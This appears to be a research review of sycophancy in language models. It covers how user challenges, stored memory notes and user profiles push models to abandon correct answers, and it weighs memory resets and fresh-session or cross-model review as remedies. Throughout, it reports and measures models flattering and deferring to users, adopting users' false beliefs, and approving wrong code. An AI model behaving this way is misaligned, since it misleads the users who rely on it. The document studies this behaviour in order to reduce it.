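| No evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented expert guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| User claims to be a layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| User claims to be a doctor | 2.91% | 9.01% |
| Correct answer already in the model's instructions | 1.34% | 6.30% |

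A single challenge made the models give in nearly three times as often, although the conversation was only one exchange old. They gave in 6.3% of the time even when their instructions included the correct answer.

Invented evidence made the models more likely to accept a claim in the user's first question, but less likely to accept one when the user challenged their answer. Ping and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and found that more of it went to assessing the user's claim and evidence after a challenge, though a bare "you're wrong" gave the models nothing to assess.

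An auditor who has approved the same estimate for years has a motive to defend it, but these models tended to abandon their own earlier answer when they went back over it in their reasoning. They gave in less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning on the earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when they spent more than 40% on it. This is only a correlation, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

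Even the main comparison, between a false claim made first and a challenge made after the model answers, is unsettled. The earlier SycEval study tested three commercial models on the same collection of medical questions and found that they gave in more often when the false claim came first. Ping and colleagues also calculated their two rates slightly differently. After a challenge, they counted only cases where the model had first answered correctly, but they applied no such filter when the claim came first.

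The models in these experiments are mostly a year or more old. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user and adapted its messages to the assistant's replies. In one kind of situation, a team lead wants help with a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. There is no evidence of intent, and the team lead keeps asking the assistant to take their side.

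Across 390 such scenarios, the assistants' failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure was dropping a sound position under pressure, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply and conclude that sycophancy builds over the conversation.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 80% of failures would come after the first reply even if all five replies were equally risky. An assistant also can't abandon a position before it has stated one, and the simulated user was meant to apply pressure throughout the conversation. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a test model failed only one of them, kept that one, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

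The same study also tested the developer's standing instructions. Telling the assistants to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. In the Meta study, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, so a paragraph of instructions may matter more than what an assistant knows about its user. But the accuracy instructions also made the assistants colder. In the 110 scenarios that tested whether they acknowledged the user's feelings, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, lowered Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without this loss of warmth, though the researchers had tuned those instructions on the same test.

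### Invented users and model judges

Most of the users in these experiments were invented, and models judged nearly all the answers. Only Jain and colleagues used real students' conversations, but they inserted questions the students had never asked.

Simulated users push back for as long as the experiment's plan requires, whereas a real person might give up after one reply, change the subject, or come back the next day with new information. Simulated users can also drift out of their roles in long conversations, as Kelley and Riedl acknowledge. The experiments therefore show how models respond to certain kinds of text, but they are much weaker evidence of how often people write such text.

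Model judges usually agree with human raters. In the study of students, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of the answers checked. The Meta judge matched human labels on about 92%. Random mistakes by a judge make a real difference look smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced the 45-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judging errors distort small rates more. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in a hundred, those errors alone would account for 1 of the 2.53 points in the medical study when the false claim came first. The judge in that study was also one of the five models it graded, and it had among the lowest rates of giving in. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of a doctor and another rater, but the researchers could not fully rule out bias.

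A bigger worry is that a judge may score warm answers as sycophantic, which would make a profile seem to cause more sycophancy than it does. Personal details made the models' answers warmer in almost every test Kelley and Riedl ran. Pulipaka and colleagues scored warmth and sycophancy separately to avoid this error.

### Memory in a product that people use

The best-known case of sycophancy in a real product did not depend on long relationships. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it had made the assistant too agreeable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, as quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*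 (2025).

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, on 2 May. The company blamed several changes that together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already been suspicious of the memory feature, but noted that OpenAI had not identified it as the definite cause.

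OpenAI's remedy was to withdraw the model update, which suggests that training was the main cause. Memory may still have made the problem worse for some users. That would fit the Meta study, in which a user profile had its largest effect on GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model from the same family.

OpenAI's account can't show whether an assistant becomes more agreeable with one person over months. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 110 users of AI companion apps as they tried a new general-purpose chatbot. By the third week, the users saw the new chatbot much as they saw their own companions. But the researchers measured users' impressions, which can change even if the chatbot's answers don't.

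*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In one, which lasted three weeks, people talked every other day to an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, or had no assistant. Because the researchers fixed how agreeable each assistant was, they could study its effect on people's relationships but not whether it would have become more agreeable by itself.

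Nobody seems to have published a study that follows real users for months and measures whether their assistant's answers change. Some people's conversations are much longer than any in these experiments. Jain and colleagues mention a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced he had discovered a new mathematical formula. The longest conversation in their own study was about 116,000 tokens, which would take a few hours to read.

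One proposal is to put test questions into people's own chat windows. To separate the effect of a user's history from the effect of changes to the model, researchers would also need to ask the same questions in a blank account on the same day. Suppose the assistant overlooks a flaw in a plan 25% of the time in the user's account in March and 42% in September, while the rates in the blank account are 20% and 30%. The rate in the user's account has risen by 17 points, but 10 of those points come from changes to the model. The effect of the user's history has grown from 5 points to 12. The researchers would have to delete each test question afterwards, or it would become part of the history they were trying to measure.

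## What happens when a memory system stores the user's beliefs

A user profile can push a model towards agreement even if every line in it is true. A memory system adds another risk because it writes notes from what the user has said, which is sometimes wrong.

### One mistaken belief, from conversation to answer

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) staged conversations between two language models, one of which played a user with a mistaken belief. In one conversation, the user claims that vegetarians and meat-eaters have similar smoking habits, and that researchers can therefore compare the two groups' health without adjusting for smoking. If meat-eaters smoke more, some of the damage from cigarettes will look like damage from meat. The assistant objects that smoking habits often differ between the groups. The user replies that smoking made little difference in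 their own large studies, and the assistant repeats its objection.

The researchers then passed the conversation to Mem0, a commercial memory system, which extracted a single note. It records that the user has analysed dietary studies and believes smoking habits are generally similar across the groups. The note is accurate about the user's opinion but omits the assistant's objection, so nobody who reads it alone can tell that there was a dispute.

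Later the model gets a multiple-choice question about lifestyle factors in comparisons of vegetarians and meat-eaters. The question doesn't mention the user's opinion, but Mem0 retrieves the note and the software lists it above the question under the heading "Available memories". The model then picks the option that fits the user's belief, although it had answered correctly without the note.

Zep, another commercial system, extracted six notes from the same conversation. The notes included both the user's claim and the assistant's advice to allow for differences in smoking, but the model still switched to the wrong answer. The model kept the right answer when the researchers replaced the notes with a short summary of who had argued what.

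### How often a stored belief changes the answer

Bensal and her co-authors, who work for Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, turned this procedure into a benchmark called MIST. Its 598 questions include 198 advanced science questions, 200 medical exam questions, and 200 short moral dilemmas with two options, one of which most people in an earlier survey had approved. For each question, a model generated a plausible misconception that leads to a particular wrong answer. Two models then generated a chat between a user and an assistant, with up to four messages from each. In the main version, the assistant politely corrects the user, who sticks to the mistaken view.

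The researchers first asked each question with no added text and kept the ones the model got right. They then asked those questions again with the chat added, or with notes from a memory system, and counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer. If the model first gets 190 questions right and then switches on 78 of them, the switching rate is 41%. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

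| Text before the question | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (question asked again) | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, close to the 50% that guessing would score. The other four models also switched far more often on moral questions with Mem0's notes than with the full chat. The rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 16.2% to 69.8% for Kimi K2.5.

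The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, and the researchers found none on a separate set of maths problems. They suggest that sycophancy is strongest when questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident. The design of the moral questions may also have contributed. In one, a bully demands lunch money from a boy called Sam, and the question is what "the user" should do. A model with a note on the user's values could reasonably read this as a request to apply them. The "wrong" answer is that Sam should run away, which isn't a mistake in the way a false belief about smoking is. The researchers used the same wording with the full chats, so it can't explain why notes had a larger effect than chats, but it may partly explain why the effect was so much larger on moral questions than on scientific ones.

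The chats were synthetic, though most raters found them at least partly realistic in 90% of the science and medical cases and 76% of the moral ones. A bigger limitation is that the user was wrong in every chat in the main test, so the results can't show how often ordinary users' notes are mistaken.

### What the user and the assistant did in the chat

Bensal and colleagues also varied how the two speakers behaved. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on the moral questions.

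| What happened in the chat | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant agreed with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant firmly objected and the user persisted | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant objected and the user gave in | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Mem0 builds its notes mainly from the user's messages, so whether the assistant had agreed or objected made almost no difference. Zep keeps some of what the assistant said, and its notes did less harm when the assistant had objected.

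With Mem0, the user's retraction cut the rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. But the user in these chats also restated the correct view, so the notes probably contained the right answer. The experiment can't show whether saying "I was wrong" would be enough by itself.

In another version, the user was right from the start and the assistant agreed. Of the moral questions GPT-5.2 had first got wrong, it corrected 72% after reading the full chat and about 87% with notes from Mem0 or MemOS. This is the best evidence in MIST for the expertise view, since a stored belief can make an assistant more accurate as well as less. But GPT-5.2 had got only about 10 of the 200 moral questions wrong, so the gap is one or two questions. On the science and medical questions, it corrected 38% to 43% of its wrong answers with notes and 40% with the full chat.

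Whether such notes help overall depends on how often the user is right. The estimates below use Mem0's notes from chats in which the assistant agreed with the user.

| | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right without notes | 190 of 200 | 350 of 398 |
| Right answers lost if every stored belief is wrong | 83 | 14 |
| Wrong answers fixed if every stored belief is right | 9 | 18 |
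| How often the user must be right for the notes to help | about 90% | about 44% |

The last row assumes that the user is no more likely to be right on the questions the model finds hard. GPT-5.2 makes few mistakes on the moral questions, so even a well-informed user can improve its answers only slightly, while a mistaken user can make many of them wrong. A better model would make even fewer mistakes for the user to correct.

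This calculation doesn't apply to facts about the user's own life. The teacher from the earlier examples is almost certainly right that she has applied for a mortgage, and the model has no other way to know. The case for memory is much stronger for notes like this, which MIST does not test.

### Keeping both sides in the notes

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and separately tested how well each version recalls facts from long conversations.

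| Version of Mem0 | Switched on moral questions | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that notes may reflect misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| With notes replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Including the assistant's messages halved the rate, but the method was crude. The researchers relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them. As a result, some notes recorded that the user held conflicting views when one of those views was the assistant's.

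Summaries worked best, and their length made no consistent difference to the switching rate, so what the notes leave out seems to matter more than how short they are. But the summaries could not be updated when a user changed their mind, and the researchers expect them to get worse as old claims pile up. The researchers tested these changes only on Mem0, and even with summaries, GPT-5.2 switched about twice as often as it did after the full chat.

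The problem resembles a poor handover between auditors, in which the new auditor receives a file containing the managers' explanation of a doubtful estimate but not the old auditor's objection to it.

### When the right note reaches the model

A good note helps only if the model uses it properly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated dialogues of about ten turns, each followed by a question. Each of its five tasks requires the model to use what the user said earlier in a different way.

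| Task | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective fact | The user associates Australia with Sydney, and the question is about the capital | Ignore the association |
| Limited scope | The user normally takes the cheapest transport but is now travelling with tired parents | Choose a more comfortable option |
| Conflict with evidence | The user likes a familiar AI model, but another is more accurate on financial reports | Follow the evidence |
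| Changed preference | The user once disliked music theory and now wants to study it | Use the newer preference |
| Personal advice | The user likes slow, realistic dramas and wants a film | Use the preference |

On factual questions, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer suggested by the user's remark 18.7% of the time with no history, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.0% to 42.7% with memory systems. The full dialogue did about as much harm as the better memory systems, whereas in MIST it did little. This is probably because MIST's assistant corrected the user, so the full dialogue included the correction, while the steps that Xiang and colleagues list for building a dialogue don't include one.

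When the user's preference conflicted with evidence, accuracy varied widely between memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 59.7% of the time with the full dialogue, 82.6% with a memory system called A-Mem and 0.7% with one called SuperMemory. SuperMemory mostly failed to retrieve the evidence, so the model received the preference without the facts against it.

A-Mem always retrieved both. But Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was right only 25.9% of the time when the researchers gave it A-Mem's notes. Across three memory systems, 61% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better retrieval could not have prevented them.

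The researchers also tried instructing the model to use preferences only when appropriate and never to let them override evidence. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the full dialogue, its accuracy rose by 31.6 percentage points on tasks where the user's preferences conflicted with evidence. But on personal advice, where it needed those preferences, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points in every setting. Averaged over the tasks, the instruction raised accuracy with the full dialogue and slightly lowered it with the memory systems.

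Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. The largest losses came on personal advice, where following the memory was correct. This doesn't fit Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that the question strengthens the influence of misleading memories. The model may instead have abandoned good answers when challenged, as models did in the study of medical questions.

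### Tests with ready-made notes

Many assistants put all their notes about a user in the context of every chat instead of retrieving only the relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copied this arrangement by giving 18 models a list of 4 to 16 notes about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the notes included one of the user's beliefs or a fact about their identity, and the question called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of these cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

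Those high failure rates come from a very demanding test. The researchers used a search program to find notes and questions that made models fail, then kept cases that also made other models fail. Each model answered three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. If only one answer is counted, GPT-5.2's rate drops to 36%, though Grok 4's is still 99%.

When the researchers removed the notes, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average, so the notes account for much of the problem but not all of it. When they swapped in notes from other cases, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. As with the profiles in the Meta study, the effect depended mostly on how the notes fitted the question.

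A filter that passes on only notes similar in meaning to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% at its strictest setting. But it also raised failures on a separate set of questions that required the notes from 20% to 97%, so almost nothing useful got through. A filter based on a language model lost less useful information but left sycophancy nearly unchanged. An objectionable note can be as relevant to a question as a useful one, so relevance alone is a poor way to tell them apart.

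However, across all 18 models, skill at using helpful notes was only weakly linked to avoiding sycophancy, which suggests that developers could improve one without giving up the other. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use helpful notes properly in only 2% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 4%, but their sycophancy failure rates were 87.5% and 100%.

### Notes that weaken resistance to a new claim

In the three benchmarks discussed so far, the user's belief reaches the model through the history. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when the user makes a false claim in the question itself. Their benchmark, *OP-Bench*, has 1,700 items based on the long conversations of 20 people. They tested six models, each without memory and with four memory methods.

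Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory. Most of this drop has little to do with deference, because only 23.5% of the items concern sycophancy. More than half test whether a model gives similar answers to different questions, and others test whether it mentions personal details for no reason.

The most relevant of these are 100 questions that each contain a factual error related to the user's interests. On a scale where 100 means the model fully resists the error, GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Qwen3-8B scored 92 without memory and between 41 and 57 with it. Even the simplest memory method, which retrieves passages of old conversation without extracting notes, lowered scores substantially.

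In these cases the user was making the claim for the first time, so the memory system had no earlier objection to lose. Memory seems to have made the models less inclined to contradict users they had information about, which looks much more like deference than a faulty record does. Or the extra text may have distracted them. Hu and colleagues found that the models paid more than twice as much attention per word to the retrieved memories as to the question.

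They also tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answers. The most effective raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered performance on a test of useful memory by as much as 8.5%. No method brought a model close to the score it got without memory.

### Lost context or deference to the person

A single note from Mem0 swayed GPT-5.2 about seven times as often as the full chats in MIST, where the user defends the mistaken belief over several messages. If models simply deferred to the person, the full chats should have had the largest effect. The result is strong evidence that the memory system itself causes much of the failure, by removing something the model needs.

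Mem0's notes leave out more than the assistant's objection. When the assistant had objected, GPT-5.2 switched 42.1% of the time with the notes and 5.3% with the full chat, a gap of 37 points. When the assistant had agreed, so there was no objection to lose, the gap was still 28 points. About three-quarters of the 37-point gap must therefore have another cause.

The way the text is presented is one likely cause. Bensal and colleagues changed only the wording around the same text. The full chat led to a switch on 12.6% of moral questions with minimal wording and 21.4% when it appeared as a list of memories. Notes led to a switch 31.2% of the time as a list of memories and 20.0% when they looked like an earlier conversation. A model may treat text under the heading "Available memories" as something it is supposed to act on. The instruction to personalise may have had a similar effect in the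 study of students.

Memory extraction can also make an opinion look like a fact. In one moral dilemma, Peter is at a bar with a very drunk friend and needs money for a taxi. The user had argued that friends trust each other in such situations. Zep stored a note that friends often enjoy being generous to the user when they are drunk, and the model switched to the wrong answer. A model that relies on this note may be acting on bad information rather than deferring to the user.

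None of the benchmarks fully separates these explanations. A direct test would give a model the same false belief in three versions: as the user's opinion, as a stranger's opinion and as a statement with no source. If all three changed its answers equally, the model would be treating its notes as evidence, and developers could help by recording who made each claim and who disputed it. If only the user's opinion had a large effect, the model would be deferring to the user, and more accurate notes would not be enough.

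The effect doesn't require a long relationship. In MIST, one chat of eight short messages produced a note that changed the model's answer.

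## Memory resets and second opinions from a fresh session

If one short chat can leave a note that sways later answers, deleting the note is an obvious remedy. But "starting fresh" can mean several things, each of which removes different text.

Suppose the teacher has spent an afternoon discussing her plan to resign and work as a private tutor. The assistant approves of the plan, and she wonders whether it is just being agreeable. She has four options.

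| What she does | Earlier turns of the chat | Stored notes about her | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | Gone | Still there | Same |
| Deletes her notes and continues the chat | Still there | Gone | Same |
| Gives the finished plan to a fresh session with memory switched off | Gone | Gone | Same |
| Gives the finished plan to a different model | Gone | Gone | Different |

Whatever she chooses, her next message still reaches the model. If she describes the plan to a fresh session as her way out of a job she hates, the new context contains much of what was in the deleted notes.

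### How much deletion can remove

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' Meta study of 14 models, a matching profile at the start of a chat raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Based on the reported rates, the average was about 21.6% without the profile and 28.5% with it. Deleting the profile therefore removes about a quarter of the inappropriate agreement. The rest comes from the model and the user's message.

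The deference that remains after a reset depends on how open the user seems to disagreement. For the teacher, the rate returns to between 14%, if she seems very open to it, and 34%, if she doesn't.

Clearing a conversation would also have done almost nothing for the users least open to hearing an objection, who had the highest rate. Without a profile, a long personal conversation raised their rate from 34.2% to 34.3%, compared with a rise from 14.0% to 16.8% for the most open users.

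Models were most likely to go along with doubtful claims that users made about themselves, and they still did so about 30% of the time after a reset.

| Subject of the user's claim | No added text | With a matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 16.6% | 21.7% |
| The nature of AI | 18.9% | 30.5% |
| The user's own self | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The profile raised the rate by about 7 points for both medium-stakes and high-stakes claims, so on average a reset helps no more when a mistake would be serious.

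Starting a new chat can make things worse. For someone with a profile who is deep in a long personal chat, the rate is 3.53 points above the model's own rate. The gap grows to 6.97 points if they open a new chat and the software adds the profile again, and shrinks to 1.70 points if they delete the profile but stay in the old chat. To close the gap, they have to delete the profile and open a new chat.

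Deleting only part of a conversation may not help much. When about a tenth of the text came from a personal conversation and the rest was technical, the rate still rose by 2.4 points, slightly more than after an entirely personal conversation.

These figures come from single answers to prewritten messages. Some of the messages used emotional pressure or hostility to win agreement, but nobody pushed back after the model had answered. If the teacher has spent an hour insisting that the assistant is wrong, a new chat also removes that pushback. In the debates that Kelley and Riedl staged, each extra round of argument made a model more likely to switch sides. The Meta team also tested only one length of conversation and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so newer assistants that reason before answering may behave differently.

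### Dropping the assistant's earlier answers

Software can also delete one side of a conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and had four models answer the user's later messages, given different parts of the history. They used GPT-5 to compare each answer with the one the same model gave when it had the full history.

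| What the model received | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each earlier answer | Often better |
| The last exchange only | Often as good |
| The user's messages only | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| The current message only | Much worse |

A full reset (last row) did the most harm. About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, but the rest referred to something earlier in the conversation.

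The shorter histories did so well partly because models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. In one conversation, the user asked for code to analyse data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer in its context, it wrote correct code. A model that checked 729 of GPT-5.2's answers found problems of this kind in 14.3% of them, across 59 of 150 conversations.

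For the three most common kinds of problem, Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared, so length alone didn't cause them. But that result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a mistake from an answer it no longer has.

These findings seem to conflict with those on memory systems. Bensal and colleagues found that a memory system did less harm when it kept the assistant's messages, which roughly halved how often GPT-5.2 adopted a user's mistaken moral belief. But in those tests the user was mistaken and the assistant's objection was the only correction, whereas the problems that Huang and colleagues describe began with the assistant.

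Suppose the teacher claims that her penicillin allergy rules out ibuprofen and the assistant corrects her. If the software keeps only her messages, the model writes its next answer with the error in its context but not the correction. If the assistant had wrongly agreed with her, keeping its answer would reinforce the error. The software can't keep only the correct answers because it has no way to identify them.

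Short summaries did best in both studies, and in both the model could still see what each side had said. But Huang and colleagues judged only whether answers were good and on topic, so their study can't show whether summaries make a model less deferential.

### Why a model might check its work better from outside

A fresh-session review goes further than a reset because the reviewer sees only the finished work. It may help, partly because models often don't correct their own mistakes.

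*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how often models still reach the right answer when an error is in the user's message and when the same error is in their own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply gives the answer as 3 and the model continues from there. Tsui tested 14 openly available models on 2,047 problems, from sums like this one to long mathematical solutions.

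The "self-correction blind spot" compares the two rates:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own ÷ success rate when the error is the user's)

If a model corrects 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21 ÷ 0.60 = 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they let stand.

However, most of these errors were planted. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves, as if they came from somebody else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models trained to reason at length before answering had a small blind spot or none. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, and it takes fewer resources than opening a new session.

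These models corrected the user's mistakes more readily than their own, so the blind spot isn't deference either. In the medical study by Ping and colleagues, models sometimes gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it. The two results suggest that a model tends to leave its own mistakes uncorrected if nobody objects, and may drop a correct answer if somebody does. A fresh session could help with both problems, as long as the user doesn't repeat the objection there.

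### The experiment on fresh-session review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one program counted Saturdays as working days, and one script credited a technology to the wrong company. The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways, three times per way.

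Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. For example, a reviewer that reports four problems, two of them matching planted errors, in a piece with five planted errors has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%.

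| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session that also saw the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The clearest result is that a second review did better in a fresh session (28.6%) than in the original one (21.7%; p = 0.004). In the original session, the second review reported about as many problems as the first, but fewer of them were real.

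The paper's first version also claimed that a fresh session beat a single review in the original session. Song withdrew this claim after checking the records. In one of the three runs of the single review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so nobody can confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, the single review scores 27.1% and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.26, up from 0.043), so it could easily be chance.

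Even the surviving result has weak points. The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs, and in the third it tied with the second review. The fresh sessions also wrote their reviews in English, while the original session wrote its reviews in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the scores, because the scoring software looked for words from a Korean list of errors.

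Even the best method found only slightly more than a quarter of the planted errors. More than two-thirds of the problems it reported matched none of them, though some of those may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

The experiment also had no user who insisted that the program was right or would have been upset to learn otherwise. The results concern how well a model finds errors, so they can't show whether a fresh session is less deferential.

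### Whether a fresh session defers less

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) comes closer to that question. A model first answered a question and then received an argument for a different answer. In one version, the user challenged the model with the argument in a reply. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them. Models accepted the new answer more often when it came as the user's reply, even when the argument was identical.

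This is good evidence for taking a dispute outside the original conversation. If the teacher and her assistant disagree about whether lenders will accept a new tutor's income, she could paste both arguments into a fresh session without saying which is hers.

Whose problem it is can also affect the answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gave models accounts of people's behaviour, presented either as somebody else's post or as the user's own story. In one example, a model judged that a person who had hidden a connection to a defendant had acted unethically. When the story was the user's own and the context mentioned that the user had been feeling sad, the model said only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. On posts from the Reddit forum where readers judge who behaved badly, information about the user's mood raised Gemini's sycophancy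 by 17 to 25 percentage points.

So the teacher should probably present the plan as someone else's and leave out how she feels about her job. She still needs to include the relevant facts, such as the mortgage application.

A claim can still influence a model after the person who made it is removed from the conversation, though. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models go on adopting claims from their context even when they are no longer acting as the user's assistant. It describes sycophancy as one case of a useful general habit of revising answers as new information arrives, in which models sometimes give an unsupported assertion too much weight. If the teacher's written plan states as fact that tutors can get a mortgage from their first month, a fresh reviewer may accept that as readily as the old assistant did. Training a model to resist such claims could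 also make it ignore information it should use.

The Meta rates give a rough idea of how much a second opinion could help. At these rates, a model goes along with a doubtful claim 28.5% of the time with the user's profile and 21.6% of the time without it. If the two failures were unrelated, a session with the profile and a fresh session without it would both go along with the claim 6.2% of the time (0.285 × 0.216). If the fresh session failed only when the first had also failed, both would do so 21.6% of the time. The true figure is probably nearer 21.6%, because the two sessions share the same weights and may read the same wording.

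Nobody seems to have measured how often a fresh session catches a problem that an earlier assistant dropped under pressure from a user. Researchers could take conversations in which a simulated user wears down an assistant, such as those in the FIGS study, give the assistant's final advice to a fresh session, and count how often the fresh session raises the dropped problem.

### Asking a different model

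A different model has different weights, so it might notice what the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had three models from other companies review the same 30 pieces of work, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The strongest, GPT-5.4, did not score significantly better or worse than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model.

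But GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude found partly different errors. Both found 41.2% of the planted errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52.2% for two fresh sessions of Claude. One review by each model therefore found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, however, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from combining different models.

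The reviewer's strength matters a lot in programming. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, and had to submit a final version without running the code.

| Writer | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
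|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts fixed 26 programs and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. GPT-5.5 also gained almost 13 points from reviewing its own drafts, about 70% of the 18-point gain from Claude's review. A user who doesn't know which model is stronger could easily get a worse answer by asking for a second opinion.

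Reviewers do much worse when the work rests on a mistaken assumption, which is closer to what happens when an assistant accepts a user's false premise. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half wrong and half correct, written for the same requests. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

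A strict reviewer can look independent without being useful. If a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong work and 50% of correct work, the user learns very little from its objection. In the BOBA tests, the rejection rates for wrong and correct work never differed by more than 15 percentage points. The reviewers had limited information about each request and might do better with more.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

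Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Song reports that on one public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

More accurate models made more similar errors. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

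Different AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

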